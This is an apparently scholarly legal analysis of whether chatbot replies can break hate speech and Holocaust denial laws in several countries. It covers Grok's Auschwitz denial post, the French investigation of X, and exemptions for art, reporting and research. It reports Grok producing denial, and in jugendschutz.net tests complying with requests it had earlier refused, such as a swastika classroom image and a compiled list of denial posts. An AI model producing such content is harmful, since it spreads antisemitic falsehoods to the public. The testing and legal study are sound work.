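The *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021* has no exception for homes. A person can commit its offences by communicating material to one other person, including by "making the material available to another person in any other way". The Scottish Government's *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* mention the dinner table as a place where threatening or abusive behaviour could occur.

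The Christian Institute (2021), a campaign group, objected that the bill lacked the protection for words spoken at home found in hate crime offences elsewhere in the UK. Members of the Scottish Parliament nevertheless rejected an amendment that would have added a defence for private dwellings, according to *The Hate Crime Bill* by the law firm Thompsons Scotland. In *The Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021*, the legal scholar Chalmers thinks that whatever the new offences cover was probably already criminal in some form. This is less certain for a private reply that its only reader asked for, since many older offences depend on somebody being alarmed or distressed.

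In case A, the view that the provider is the speaker therefore matters most in Scotland. The user has communicated with nobody, but the provider has made the leaflet available to another person. For racial hatred, the prosecution would also have to prove that the provider intended to stir up hatred or that a reasonable person would think hatred likely to be stirred up. The provider could argue that the communication was reasonable, and if there is enough evidence to raise that defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A schedule to the *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021* also contains an exception for hosting, so a provider would probably try to present itself as a host.

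### Similar answers to millions of people

A large provider may give similar answers to a million people in a day, so it is arguably addressing the public, though one person at a time.

Courts have accepted similar reasoning for leaflets. In *Jones v Scully* (2002), the Federal Court of Australia applied the "otherwise than in private" rule to a woman who had put antisemitic leaflets into letterboxes in Tasmania, although each leaflet reached a single household. German courts recognise bulk dissemination (*Mengenverbreitung*), under which a person disseminates a text by giving one recipient the first of several copies, if they intend the rest for other people.

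A Canadian telephone service is even closer to a chatbot. John Ross Taylor and the Western Guard Party distributed cards with a Toronto number, and people who called it heard recorded messages denigrating Jews. Human rights law at the time prohibited repeatedly communicating hate messages by telephone. The Supreme Court upheld this ban in *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Taylor* (1990). The majority considered the messages public in their overall effect, although each caller listened alone. The precedent is limited because the statute, unlike the Criminal Code, did not exclude private conversation, and Parliament repealed the provision in 2013.

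In all these cases, many people received the same material. To apply the cases to a chatbot, a court should count the people who received substantially the same hateful content, not everyone who used the service. Suppose 200,000 people ask whether a minority is dangerous, and 1% of the replies claim that its members kidnap children. About 2,000 people have received the same accusation, as many as a leaflet drop in a small town might reach. But if one user asks the chatbot to write a hateful leaflet about one town, the count is one, and the provider's millions of harmless replies do not increase it.

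A person who fills letterboxes also knows that many people will receive the same text, whereas a provider may not notice that its chatbot keeps repeating an accusation until somebody complains. The argument is more convincing if the provider planned the repetition, for example by instructing its chatbot to tell everyone who asks about the town that the minority should leave. The wording would vary, but the provider would have chosen the message that everyone received.

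German cases about closed chat groups show that the number of readers alone is a poor guide. Hoven and Witting compare four groups in which police officers had exchanged messages:

| Group | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chat with 14 members | An officer received a penal order (a conviction without trial), which he contested |
| Berlin chat with 12 members | Investigators searched officers' homes |
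| Münster chat with 21 officers | Prosecutors dropped the case because the chat was not public enough |
| Frankfurt chat with at most 10 members | The regional court refused to let the case go to trial |

Hoven and Witting conclude that people can hardly tell when they risk breaking the law. They propose that a statement should count as public if it could reach, directly or indirectly, a group whose membership nobody can track or control. Courts would consider the group's size, whether its members are identifiable and how well they know each other. A chatbot's users are numerous, mostly strangers to one another and unknown to the provider, so as a group they would easily meet this test. But each user receives a separate reply. The one-to-many argument depends on whether a court should look at one reply or at all of them together, which the proposal does not settle.

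### Text available on request

The other argument for treating a private reply as public is that anyone can open an account. A web page is public even if its readers visit it one by one, and a defender of this argument would say the same of a chatbot that writes hateful text for anyone who asks.

Courts have repeatedly treated online texts as public without counting readers. In *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2000), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German criminal law applied to texts an Australian citizen had put on a foreign server if internet users in Germany could reach them and they were capable of disturbing the peace there. Two years later, in *Jones v Toben*, an Australian court held that the same man's website, which had no password, was not private. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), the defendants objected that the evidence showed only one police officer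 downloading their racist material. The English Court of Appeal replied that the prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had read it.

The French definition supports the argument even more strongly. A 2004 statute defines online communication to the public as the transmission of digital data "on individual request", unless the data are private correspondence. The first part describes a chatbot almost perfectly, so a French court would have to decide whether a reply is private correspondence, which usually means a message intended for one or more identified people. The reply goes to one account, but an automatic answer to an anonymous visitor does not much resemble such a message.

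Copyright law offers some support as well. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, LG München I held that OpenAI had made song lyrics available to the public through ChatGPT's replies, although each reply appeared in one user's window.

But unlike a leaflet made to order, the websites and the lyrics were fixed before anyone asked for them, and every visitor could obtain the same text. A copy shop open to everyone does not publish every text a customer might bring in. Similarly, a chatbot open to everyone offers the public a way of producing texts rather than a particular text.

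A defender could answer that the distinction disappears if a model responds predictably. If 95 of 100 people who ask a neutral question about the minority get the same call to expel it, that call is about as available as a paragraph on a website. This argument holds for neutral questions but not for leaflets that users request, even if the model writes one every time, because the users supply what makes them hateful.

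Extending the argument to everything a model can write would also make the offence almost limitless. A company that released a model without effective safeguards, or a researcher who put such a model online for download, would have made countless hateful texts available to the public before anyone entered a prompt. Section 130(2) also requires hateful content, which a model file does not yet contain.

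### Offences before publication

Some offences, such as the possession offence in *Part III Racial Hatred*, can be committed before the material has an audience. The court considers what publication the possessor has in view, or may reasonably be inferred to have in view. A user who asks a chatbot for a racist leaflet to hand out later may therefore be guilty as soon as they have it, even if they then abandon the plan. A user who only wanted to see what the chatbot would write is not guilty.

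It is less clear whether the user possesses a leaflet stored only in the chat history on the provider's servers. In *R v Porter* (2006), a case about indecent images, the Court of Appeal held that a man did not possess files he had deleted and could no longer retrieve, which suggests that possession depends on control. A user can open, copy and delete the leaflet at any time, so a court would probably find possession. The exception for homes does not apply to possession, so it does not help this user, and a magistrate can authorise the police to search a home for such material. The provider's servers also hold the leaflet, but an ordinary provider does not hold it with a view to publication.

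The corresponding German provision covers obtaining, supplying, offering and advertising hateful content as well as producing and stocking it. This makes it unnecessary to decide whether the user or the provider produced the leaflet, because a user who plans to hand it out has at least obtained it, and the provider has arguably supplied it.

Most providers still commit no offence, because they do not act for the purpose of spreading hatred or helping others to spread it. A provider that trains a chatbot to write racist campaign material and offers it to activists has this purpose. The people responsible for that provider could be guilty as soon as the chatbot delivers its first leaflet in a private chat, regardless of who counts as the speaker.

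In Scotland, by contrast, the possession offence has since April 2024 no longer covered written material that someone means to display, publish or distribute. A Scottish user who keeps the leaflet for Saturday therefore does not commit that offence, and cannot commit the new one until someone else receives the text. Canada also has no general possession offence for such texts, but its courts can order the seizure of hate propaganda kept for sale or distribution.

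### Shared links and bots in public threads

A user can easily make a private reply public, because many chatbots let users create a link that opens the conversation for anyone who has it. A user who posts the link to the leaflet on a public page publishes the leaflet just as if they had pasted the text there. If the user sends the link to one friend, it matters under German law whether the user wants or expects the friend to pass it on, while under Scottish law the friend already meets the requirement of another person. The provider stores the shared page at the user's request, so it has a better claim to be a host of that page than of the original reply, although its own system composed the text.

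Users do not always know who will be able to read a conversation they share. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok after users pressed its share button. A user who meant to show a leaflet to one friend could have made it available to everyone. Under *Keegstra*, such an accident would not make a private communication criminal in Canada. The provider has a weaker argument that the publication was accidental, because it designed the button and decided whether search engines could read the pages.

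When a chatbot answers in an open thread, as in case C, readers need no link, and the post is public under every law in the table. It is public even if the bot addresses it to one person, just as an insult shouted at one neighbour in the street is public. The Hamburg court readily treated such a post as a statement to the public by xAI.

Some messaging services also let users call a chatbot into a closed group. If the chatbot writes the leaflet there, the audience is the group, and the inconsistent German decisions about police chats apply. The provider may not know how many people are reading, but the user who called the chatbot can usually see who the members are. This makes it easier to hold the user responsible for spreading the text, whoever counts as its author.

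## Holocaust denial written by a model

A chatbot's reply in a public thread can break a denial law without attacking anyone if it answers a history question wrongly. Incitement offences require words that stir up or call for hatred, discrimination or violence, while denial offences forbid a particular claim about the past, even in calm, polite text. People constantly ask chatbots factual questions and some of the answers are false, so a model can produce denial by accident more easily than a call to drive out a minority.

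### What the denial laws forbid

France's Gayssot Act of 1990 added Article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article's first paragraph punishes anyone who publicly contests the existence of Nazi crimes against humanity, as the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defines them. It covers crimes committed by members of an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, such as the SS, or by anyone whom a French or international court convicted of such crimes. French courts also apply the article to people who only insinuate that the crimes did not happen, or who grossly understate the number of victims in bad faith.

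Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to approve of, deny or trivialise the genocide committed under Nazi rule. The act must take place publicly or in a meeting, and in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that denial normally meets this last condition by its nature, while trivialisation does not.

These two laws go further than the EU's Framework Decision of 2008, which requires member states to punish denial only where it is likely to incite violence or hatred against a group.

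| Law | Forbidden conduct | Further condition | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Framework Decision, Art. 1(1)(c) and (d) | Publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes; limb (d) covers the Nazi crimes | Likely to incite violence or hatred against a protected group or a member of it | States must set a maximum of at least 1 to 3 years |
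| France, press law, Art. 24 bis, first paragraph | Publicly contesting the Nazi crimes against humanity | None | 1 year |
| Germany, Criminal Code, s. 130(3) | Approving of, denying or trivialising the Nazi genocide, publicly or in a meeting | Capable of disturbing the public peace | 5 years |
| Canada, Criminal Code, s. 319(2.1) | Wilfully promoting antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust | Not in private conversation | 2 years |

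Holocaust denial is not itself a crime in Britain or the United States. British prosecutors have sometimes used other laws. In 2018, a court convicted the blogger Alison Chabloz of sending grossly offensive material over a public network, for songs mocking the Holocaust.

Suppose a chatbot politely states in a public thread that the gas chambers at Auschwitz served to disinfect clothing. The wording of the French law covers this sentence as it stands, and the wording of the German law covers it almost as easily. Under the EU minimum standard, a court would also have to decide whether the post was likely to incite hatred. In Canada, the prosecution would have to identify someone who wanted to promote antisemitism, and it would fail if the sentence was a mistake.

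### Where the human rights courts draw the line

The French philosopher Roger Garaudy wrote a book that called the murder of the Jews a myth, and French courts convicted him. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint. It held that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research, and that its real aim is to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse the victims of falsifying history. Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others, so the court held that Garaudy could not rely on freedom of expression to defend his denial.

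The Strasbourg court reached a different result for denial of the Armenian genocide. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had called the genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland, and the Swiss courts convicted him. In 2015 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber found by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It reasoned that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, that his words did not amount to a call for hatred, and that nothing in Switzerland's own situation made a criminal penalty necessary. The judges distinguished Holocaust denial, which they said states may punish more because it must invariably be seen, in the countries concerned, as a sign of antisemitism and anti-democratic ideology than because the Holocaust is a proven fact.

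In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the speaker was a far-right member of a regional parliament. He had referred to the "so-called Holocaust" in a speech there the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day, and German courts convicted him of defamation and of violating the memory of the dead. The European Court of Human Rights found no reason to intervene. It stressed that he had planned the speech, chosen his words deliberately and disguised his message.

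Laws against Holocaust denial are disputed. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the ICCPR, upheld the conviction of the French denier Robert Faurisson. But in 2011 the Committee said in a general comment that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. Its main worry is that a state allowed to enforce one historical truth through criminal law can enforce others, including versions of history that suit it.

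The Strasbourg court's reasoning applies only partly to a chatbot, because Garaudy had an aim and Pastörs had a plan, while a model that makes a false statement about Auschwitz has neither. The explanation in *Perinçek* applies better because it concerns how denial must be seen, and a false post under Grok's name can encourage antisemites whether or not anyone meant it to. That risk is a good reason to let a state order the post's removal, but a much weaker reason to imprison a manager for an error that nobody at the company had noticed.

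### Grok's post about Auschwitz

French prosecutors are testing how far criminal law reaches when a model writes Holocaust denial. But their investigation began with two reports, received on 12 January 2025 from a member of parliament and a senior official, that X's algorithm might be serving foreign interference. That July the Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's public prosecutor's office, assigned the gendarmerie to investigate the platform.

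On 17 November 2025, Grok replied in French to a user on X. According to the post, the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, not for mass executions. The post also included the claim that the traces of cyanide were tiny, which supposedly fitted decontamination but not repeated killing.

Holocaust deniers have used this argument for decades, and it mixes true statements with false ones. Zyklon B was a commercial pesticide that the camp used to delouse clothing, but the SS also used it to murder most of the more than 1.1 million people killed there. The smaller residues in the gas chambers don't contradict this, because the gas kills people at far lower concentrations, and much faster, than it kills lice. A model trained on the writing of both historians and deniers can easily start with the true statements and continue with the deniers'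 conclusion.

The post was still online on Wednesday evening and had a million views, according to an agency report in Justice Info, *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Auschwitz museum had drawn attention to it, and heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* describes an exchange in which the museum objected and the chatbot kept answering. In later posts, Grok wrote that its earlier reply was wrong and had been deleted, according to an Associated Press report on NDTV. The Jewish Chronicle quotes one correction that calls the reality of the Holocaust "indisputable".

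These corrections are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew. Grok generates a correction the same way it generates an error, in reply to a user, so its apology does not show that an employee had read the post. Internal records of the deletion would be far more useful to a prosecutor because they could show who acted and when.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), France's oldest human rights league, and the anti-racist group SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint for denial of crimes against humanity. They also reported the post to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to the media regulator Arcom. In *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), the two groups argued that the episode was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and its moderation is lacking. But recommendation algorithms decide who sees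 a post, so they explain the post's million views better than its text. The groups' argument applies to the text only if hateful posts on X also influence what Grok writes, as xAI had suggested after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025.

Three ministers, among them Roland Lescure, also reported Grok's posts to the prosecutor. According to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*, they called the content "manifestly illicit" and thought it might be racist defamation as well as Holocaust denial. The prosecutors had already added it to their investigation and announced that they would analyse how the AI works.

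### From the search to the investigating judges

On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices in the presence of Europol, the EU's police agency. The Parquet de Paris (2026) described its approach at this stage as "constructive" and aimed at making X comply with French law. It invited Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the de facto and legal managers of X at the relevant time, and summoned employees as witnesses that week. LDH welcomed the search in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026) as a step towards establishing the platform's responsibility.

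Neither manager came. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reports that prosecutors had merely "taken note" of the absences, and the investigation went on without them. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) lists Holocaust denial, child abuse material and sexual deepfakes among the subjects of the investigation.

On 6 May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to take over. They listed nine suspected offences, mostly concerning images or data, with Holocaust denial last. The Parquet de Paris (2026) wants the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and the companies X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). If a suspect ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).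 Musk had called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, before the Auschwitz post.

To place someone under formal investigation, a step before any charge for trial, the judges need serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. They can later drop the case. Musk had apparently not been placed under formal investigation by the end of August 2026. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for this step in a book due out on 2 September.

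SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*. The prosecutors did not name SpaceX in their May request.

### Accomplices to whom?

English-language reports often describe the denial count as complicity. The Associated Press wrote of "complicity in denying crimes against humanity" by Grok, and *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) used nearly the same words. But the prosecutors' own lists, from February and May, use the word "complicité" only for child abuse images. The May list describes the denial count as denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok.

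The difference matters because an accomplice needs a principal offender. In France the principal does not have to be identified or convicted, but somebody must have committed a punishable act, and the accomplice must have knowingly helped or incited it. Grok cannot be the principal because it is a program. If Musk were an accomplice to the denial, the most obvious principal would be the user Grok was answering.

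Treating the user as the principal offender would make sense if they had tried to obtain a denial. The announcement of the complaint quotes the chatbot's answer but not the user's question. If the user asked neutrally what the rooms at Auschwitz were for, they denied nothing, and there is no principal offender for anyone to assist.

"Facilitated" is vaguer. Read literally, it means that some person denied the Holocaust and Grok made this easier, which treats the chatbot as a tool. In November the prosecutors referred to denialist remarks "relayed" by Grok, which suggests that the remarks were somebody else's. Swissinfo's *France* includes the word in the original French. In February the prosecutors wrote that Grok's functioning had "led to" the spread of such content. None of these phrases identifies a speaker, and none binds the judges, since French investigating judges examine facts and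 can classify them differently.

In *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, Godard (2026) repeats a rumour, based on unconfirmed press reports, that magistrates want to treat X as co-author of its users' offences rather than their host. The idea concerns what users write, and prosecutors would hardly need it for Grok's posts, because X's claim to merely host those is weak anyway.

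### The French order of liability

French press law has its own method for choosing the principal offender, which may matter more than the label in the prosecutors' list. For printed matter, the principal is the first of these who can be prosecuted: the publisher, the author, the printer, then those who sell or distribute the text. When the publisher is the principal, the author becomes an accomplice. A French report of "complicity" can therefore mean that the accused wrote the words, which is nearly the opposite of what an English reader would expect.

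A 1982 law on audiovisual communication adapts this order to broadcasting and the internet. The publishing director is the principal offender if the message was fixed before it reached the public, as with a recorded programme. If it was not, as with a remark in a live broadcast, the author is liable first, then the producer. The law makes this distinction because a director can check a recording before it airs but not a guest's live remark.

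Whether a bot's post is fixed in advance depends partly on the technology. In many chat windows, the words appear while the model is still generating them, which resembles a live broadcast. On X, the software completes the reply before publishing it. The full text therefore exists briefly before publication, and the provider can have another program check it then. Even if no human could have read it in time, the provider chose to publish without a human check, and a newspaper that printed unread letters could not use its own haste as a defence. Treating Grok's posts as fixed in advance therefore seems the better view, though no French court appears to have decided the point.

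On that view the publishing director of the account is the principal offender. When a company provides the service, the director is normally its legal representative. French courts consider checking the content part of the director's job, so not having read the text is no excuse. The director can therefore be convicted without proof that they wanted or knew of the particular post, which spares prosecutors a difficulty they face elsewhere. An online publisher has a defence for contributions sent in by internet users, provided the publisher did not know of the message or removed it promptly once they knew. That defence would fit the model's own sentences badly, because no user sent them in.

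If a court decides that the post was not fixed in advance, it has to look for an author. A user who dictated the denial could plausibly be the author. If the user asked only a neutral question, there is no author, and the court would turn to the producer, whom French courts have described as the person who took the initiative in creating an online service for exchanging opinions. Musk could fit that description, although a chatbot is not quite a discussion forum. In 2011 the Constitutional Council ruled that producers cannot be guilty merely because of a user's message that they did not know about before it went online. Again, this protection concerns messages from users, and a court would have to decide whether to extend it to messages generated by a chatbot.

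French law excludes companies from criminal liability for press offences covered by these rules, so the three companies could presumably be convicted only on counts other than Holocaust denial. The prosecutors' list is consistent with this because it does not match counts to suspects. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, so it is hard to see how she could be held responsible for the denial offence unless the judges find earlier denials by Grok.

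### The tests by jugendschutz.net

A single post is little evidence of how often a chatbot denies the Holocaust or how easily a user can make it do so. The German youth protection centre jugendschutz.net examined the second question in its report *Grok*, published in May 2026. In early 2026 its staff tested Grok within X and on Grok's separate website, repeating some requests they had made in the summer of 2025.

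Grok produced a picture of a classroom with a swastika flag and, as instructed, put a slogan on the classroom board that called Auschwitz a lie. At the testers' request, it also compiled a list of 20 posts on X that denied or played down the Holocaust, with profile names, links, dates and reactions. The list's only historical context was half a sentence noting that the posts showed a range of denial rhetoric. In August 2025, Grok had refused the same request, saying that such a list could amplify harmful narratives.

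When shown an image with a picture of Hitler and speculation about the "true" death tolls in the camps, Grok replied that X's official rules do not allow classic Holocaust denial. But it described a drawing of a prisoner in camp clothing kissing an SS officer as a playful invitation to a fantasy.

The jugendschutz.net testers infer that xAI loosened Grok's rules within six months. That is plausible, especially since Grok also drew swastikas more readily than before. But the report does not say how many times the testers tried each denial request. If they tried a request once on each occasion, an unchanged model that refuses it half the time would have a 25% chance of refusing in August and complying in January. Twenty attempts each time, with 18 refusals in August and two in January, would be much better evidence.

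The testers asked Grok for Holocaust denial, or for posts containing it, and found that Grok had poor defences against people who want such material. They did not report asking neutral questions about the gas chambers and counting the false answers, so the tests also don't show how often Grok makes errors like the Paris post.

The report notes that generating Holocaust denial is not necessarily an offence if nobody disseminates it publicly. It makes an exception for questions that users ask Grok in a post on X, because the answer is then public too. The testers' private results could still have legal consequences for a user who plans to publish them, since German rules on producing and obtaining hateful content also cover denial.

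### Error, denial on request and quotation

A chatbot can write that Zyklon B was used only for disinfection in response to quite different requests. A student asks what Zyklon B was for and gets this false answer. A denier asks for an essay claiming that nobody died in the gas chambers. A teacher asks for the deniers' main arguments together with the evidence against them. A filter that checks only for the sentence about disinfection would treat all three cases alike.

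The student has not denied anything. If the answer appeared in a private window, the French and German denial offences do not apply to the provider either, because nobody made the claim publicly. If it appeared in a public thread, the publishing director may be liable under the French order of liability, while a German prosecutor would need to find an individual who at least accepted that Grok would publish denial. German courts do not acquit deniers merely because they believe their own claims, but this does not help a prosecutor convict a manager who never knew that the claim existed. Repeating the student's question many times could show how serious the fault is. One false answer in 10,000 would suggest an occasional error, while 3,000 would suggest a problem in the training or instructions that the provider should have found.

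A denier who posts the essay is responsible for it in the same way as the user who hands out the leaflet in case B. The provider can also instruct the model to deny the Holocaust, as Gab did with its chatbots. A user who asks such a chatbot an innocent question is in the student's position, and the person who wrote the instructions is in the denier's.

Many requests will be less clear. A user who asks why the walls at Auschwitz contain so little cyanide may be asking in good faith after reading a denier's post, or may want Grok to write another one, and the wording alone won't show which. This is easier for a provider to handle than a request for a leaflet. The provider doesn't have to guess the user's motive, because a truthful answer helps the honest user and gives the denier nothing to post.

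Courts judge a text as a whole, so an answer that sets out a denialist claim, such as the argument about residues, and then explains why it is wrong is not denial, even without the exemptions for teaching and research. The list of 20 posts that Grok compiled is harder to classify. Grok did not itself write that the Holocaust was invented, and the links showed who had written the posts. But a list without any rebuttal also helps people find denial, and publishing it could spread the content even if nobody adopts the claims as their own.

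Where a chatbot places its rebuttal also matters. If it puts the deniers' argument in one paragraph and the refutation in the next, a user can post the first paragraph without the second. That user has then denied the Holocaust, even though the chatbot's full answer was lawful. Selective copying is harder when the chatbot corrects each claim in the same sentence that states it.

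## Exemptions for art, reporting and research

A history teacher may want pupils to read a Holocaust denier's argument and refute it, although posting the same argument online would be a crime in some countries. Some hate speech laws list purposes for which people may use otherwise forbidden content. Others define the offence so narrowly that most honest uses fall outside it. When a chatbot writes the text, only the user knows its purpose.

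### What the statutes exempt

| Provision | What it exempts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Criminal Code, s. 86(4), which s. 130 adopts | Civic information, preventing unconstitutional activities, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes | The act must serve the purpose; no exemption from s. 130(1) |
| Canada, Criminal Code, s. 319(3) | True statements; statements on matters of public interest; pointing out hatred in order to remove it | Proof of truth; a reasonable belief in truth; good faith |
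| Australia, Racial Discrimination Act, s. 18D | Artistic works; academic, artistic, scientific and other public-interest purposes; fair reports and comment | The person must act "reasonably and in good faith" |

German lawyers call their exemption the social adequacy clause. It is part of an offence about the propaganda of banned organisations, and it also applies to parts of section 130 of the Criminal Code. The text reprinted in *German Criminal Code Section 130* (2018) applies the clause to spreading hateful content and denying Nazi crimes, but not to incitement under subsection 1. Legislators have since renumbered the provisions, but the clause still does not cover that incitement. Novelists seldom need an exemption from subsection 1, because it covers only a person's own statements, and a villain's tirade is not normally the novelist's own.

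Where the clause applies, there is no offence, according to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a briefing on banned symbols by the German parliament's research service. An older wording, reprinted by the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, exempted "the propaganda material or the act" if it served one of the listed purposes. The current version, in Bohlander and Reusch's English translation of the code, refers only to the act. The current wording suits generated text, which has no purpose until somebody uses it.

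Canada's list of defences, in section 319(3), includes neither art nor teaching, so a novelist or teacher relies mainly on the requirement that the accused wilfully promoted hatred. The defences do not apply to inciting hatred in a public place. An accused who claims that a statement was true has to prove it, as the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990). The public-interest defence requires reasonable grounds for believing the statement. A user who repeats a chatbot's invented accusation against a minority would struggle to show that the chatbot's output provided such grounds.

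In 2026, Parliament repealed another defence, which had protected good-faith opinions on religious subjects. The code published by the Government of Canada now lists journalism, education and art as legitimate purposes, but only for the new offence of promoting hatred by publicly displaying certain symbols, such as a swastika.

Australia's section 18D is the broadest of the three for artists. *The artistic speech exemption in Australian racial discrimination regulation* describes artistic expression as having a privileged place under the Act. But every exemption is subject to the words "reasonably and in good faith", according to HRLC's fact sheet *Australia's Racial Vilification Laws*. In *Bropho v Human Rights & Equal Opportunity Commission* (2004), the Federal Court of Australia considered what those words mean for a newspaper cartoon that satirised a dispute among Indigenous people over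 the return of a 19th-century Aboriginal leader's head from England. The newspaper kept its exemption, but the court had to consider the newspaper's conduct as well as the cartoon.

### The journalist and the Greenjackets

In 1985 the Danish television journalist Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed three members of the Greenjackets, a racist youth group in Copenhagen, for five or six hours. He cut the recording to a few minutes, in which the youths compared black people to animals and described throwing paint at an immigrant while he slept. Danish courts convicted the three youths and convicted Jersild of aiding them. The Danish Supreme Court pointed out that the remarks would hardly have been punishable if Jersild had not brought them to a wide audience.

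In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found by twelve votes to seven that the journalist Jersild's conviction violated his freedom of expression. The judges accepted that he had sought out the youths he interviewed, and had expected and encouraged their racist remarks. But they found that the item as a whole did not appear, from an objective point of view, to have the purpose of spreading racist views. The presenter had introduced it as a report on racism, Jersild had contradicted some of the claims, and the programme was aimed at a well-informed audience. The youths had no such protection for the same remarks.

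Four of the dissenting judges considered a clear statement of disapproval "absolutely necessary", because Jersild had kept the crudest remarks, in which some viewers might find support for their prejudices. In their view, good intentions were not enough for a journalist who had provoked the statements himself. The majority answered that courts should not tell journalists which reporting technique to use.

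A journalist who gets a chatbot to write racist posts and publishes the worst to expose the chatbot's failings is in much the same position as Jersild. A journalist who uses generated posts to show what racists think has a weaker argument, because the posts are evidence only of what a model will write, whereas the public learned something about real people from Jersild's interview with the Greenjackets.

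The judgment also mentions a Danish law of 1991, passed after the broadcast, which usually holds people responsible for statements they make in recorded programmes. If the programme does not identify the speaker, the editor is responsible instead, even without intent or negligence. A similar rule for generated text would make whoever chose to publish it responsible, without anyone having to decide who spoke.

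### Dialogue for a novel

Suppose a user writes: "My novel is about a town that turns on its minority. Write the speech in which the baker calls on his neighbours to drive them out." The generated speech could have the same wording as the leaflet in case B. If the user is telling the truth, the artistic purpose belongs to the user, who decides what role the speech plays in the book.

It is less obvious that this purpose also covers the provider. The German clause covers acts that serve art, whether or not the person acting is an artist. A typist who prepares a manuscript serves art, and so, arguably, does a provider that supplies the baker's speech. The provider's motive is commercial, but so is a publisher's. The argument does depend on the user's honesty, because supplying the speech serves art only if the user is really writing a novel.

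The provider will rarely need the exemption, though, because a private reply to an adult is seldom an offence anyway.

If the user lied about writing a novel and prints the speech as a leaflet, the exemption never applied to the user. The lie may even help the prosecution, since the chat log is evidence that the user knew the request needed an excuse. For the provider, the question is what its employees knew. Under the German code, people who are unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lack intention, and each participant answers only for their own guilt. An employee who had read the request and believed it would therefore normally not be guilty. Usually only the program has processed the request, so nobody at the company has any belief about the novel.

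Even an honest novelist can get into trouble by later posting the baker's speech on its own, with no mention of the book. The post is a new act, and a court would ask what purpose it served. German case law on banned symbols suggests how strict a court might be when someone claims to have used forbidden content critically. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, opposition to the banned organisation has to be completely clear at first glance. Crossed-out swastikas on goods for punks passed this test. A caricature showing a soldier with a swastika armband as the reflection of an apparently Israeli soldier failed, because viewers had to think about it to see the point. The test concerns symbols and is separate from the exemption for art, but it would be risky for the novelist to rely on readers guessing that a character is speaking.

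### Examples for a hate speech detector

A moderation team that wants to train a detector may ask a chatbot for 5,000 hateful posts about twenty groups. Nobody needs to believe the posts, and the team may delete them after training. Germany's research exemption fits this request well if it comes from a university. A company that filters comments for profit has a plausible but less certain argument that it is preventing unconstitutional activities or pursuing a "similar purpose".

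Canada's defence of pointing out hatred "for the purpose of removal" fits the finished detector better than the generated posts used to train it. The detector points out hateful posts so that people can remove them, while the training examples are new hateful posts. The team's better argument is that it does not want to promote hatred in the first place.

The provider contributes more here than in the novel, because the model supplies thousands of texts and perhaps most of the ideas in them. That still does not give the provider a hateful purpose. But if the user lied, the consequences may be worse, because a file that can train a detector to recognise hate speech can also train another model to write it, or supply a network of fake accounts with a month of posts.

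Researchers have a good reason to publish the data, because others need it to check their results. But giving the file only to people who apply for it would serve that purpose almost as well, so an Australian court might ask whether putting it on an open website was reasonable. Anyone who copies the examples into a social network without the labels that mark them as hateful cannot rely on the researchers' exemption.

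### Propaganda for a history lesson

Teaching is an exempt purpose in Germany. The exemption matters more for a worksheet for 15-year-olds than for a novel for adults, because the German rule on minors is stricter. If a pupil asks the chatbot for the text for homework, the provider is supplying it to a minor. The provider could argue that this serves teaching, but it would be relying on what the pupil typed to show that purpose.

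The Keegstra case shows that a teaching job is not an exemption in itself, so a court has to look at what the teacher does with the text. Students who work out how a leaflet creates fear of a minority are learning about propaganda, but if they have to copy the leaflet as fact, they are being given propaganda.

Archives also hold many old texts that the teacher could use instead of generating a new one. A genuine leaflet from the 1930s has a date and an author, and pupils can learn what followed. A generated imitation has none of this context, and if the model writes it in modern language, it may work better as propaganda today than the original would. But a teacher may want a short text at the pupils' reading level, or one about an invented group so that no child in the class is its target. A text about an invented group would serve many lessons just as well and would largely remove the danger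 of misuse.

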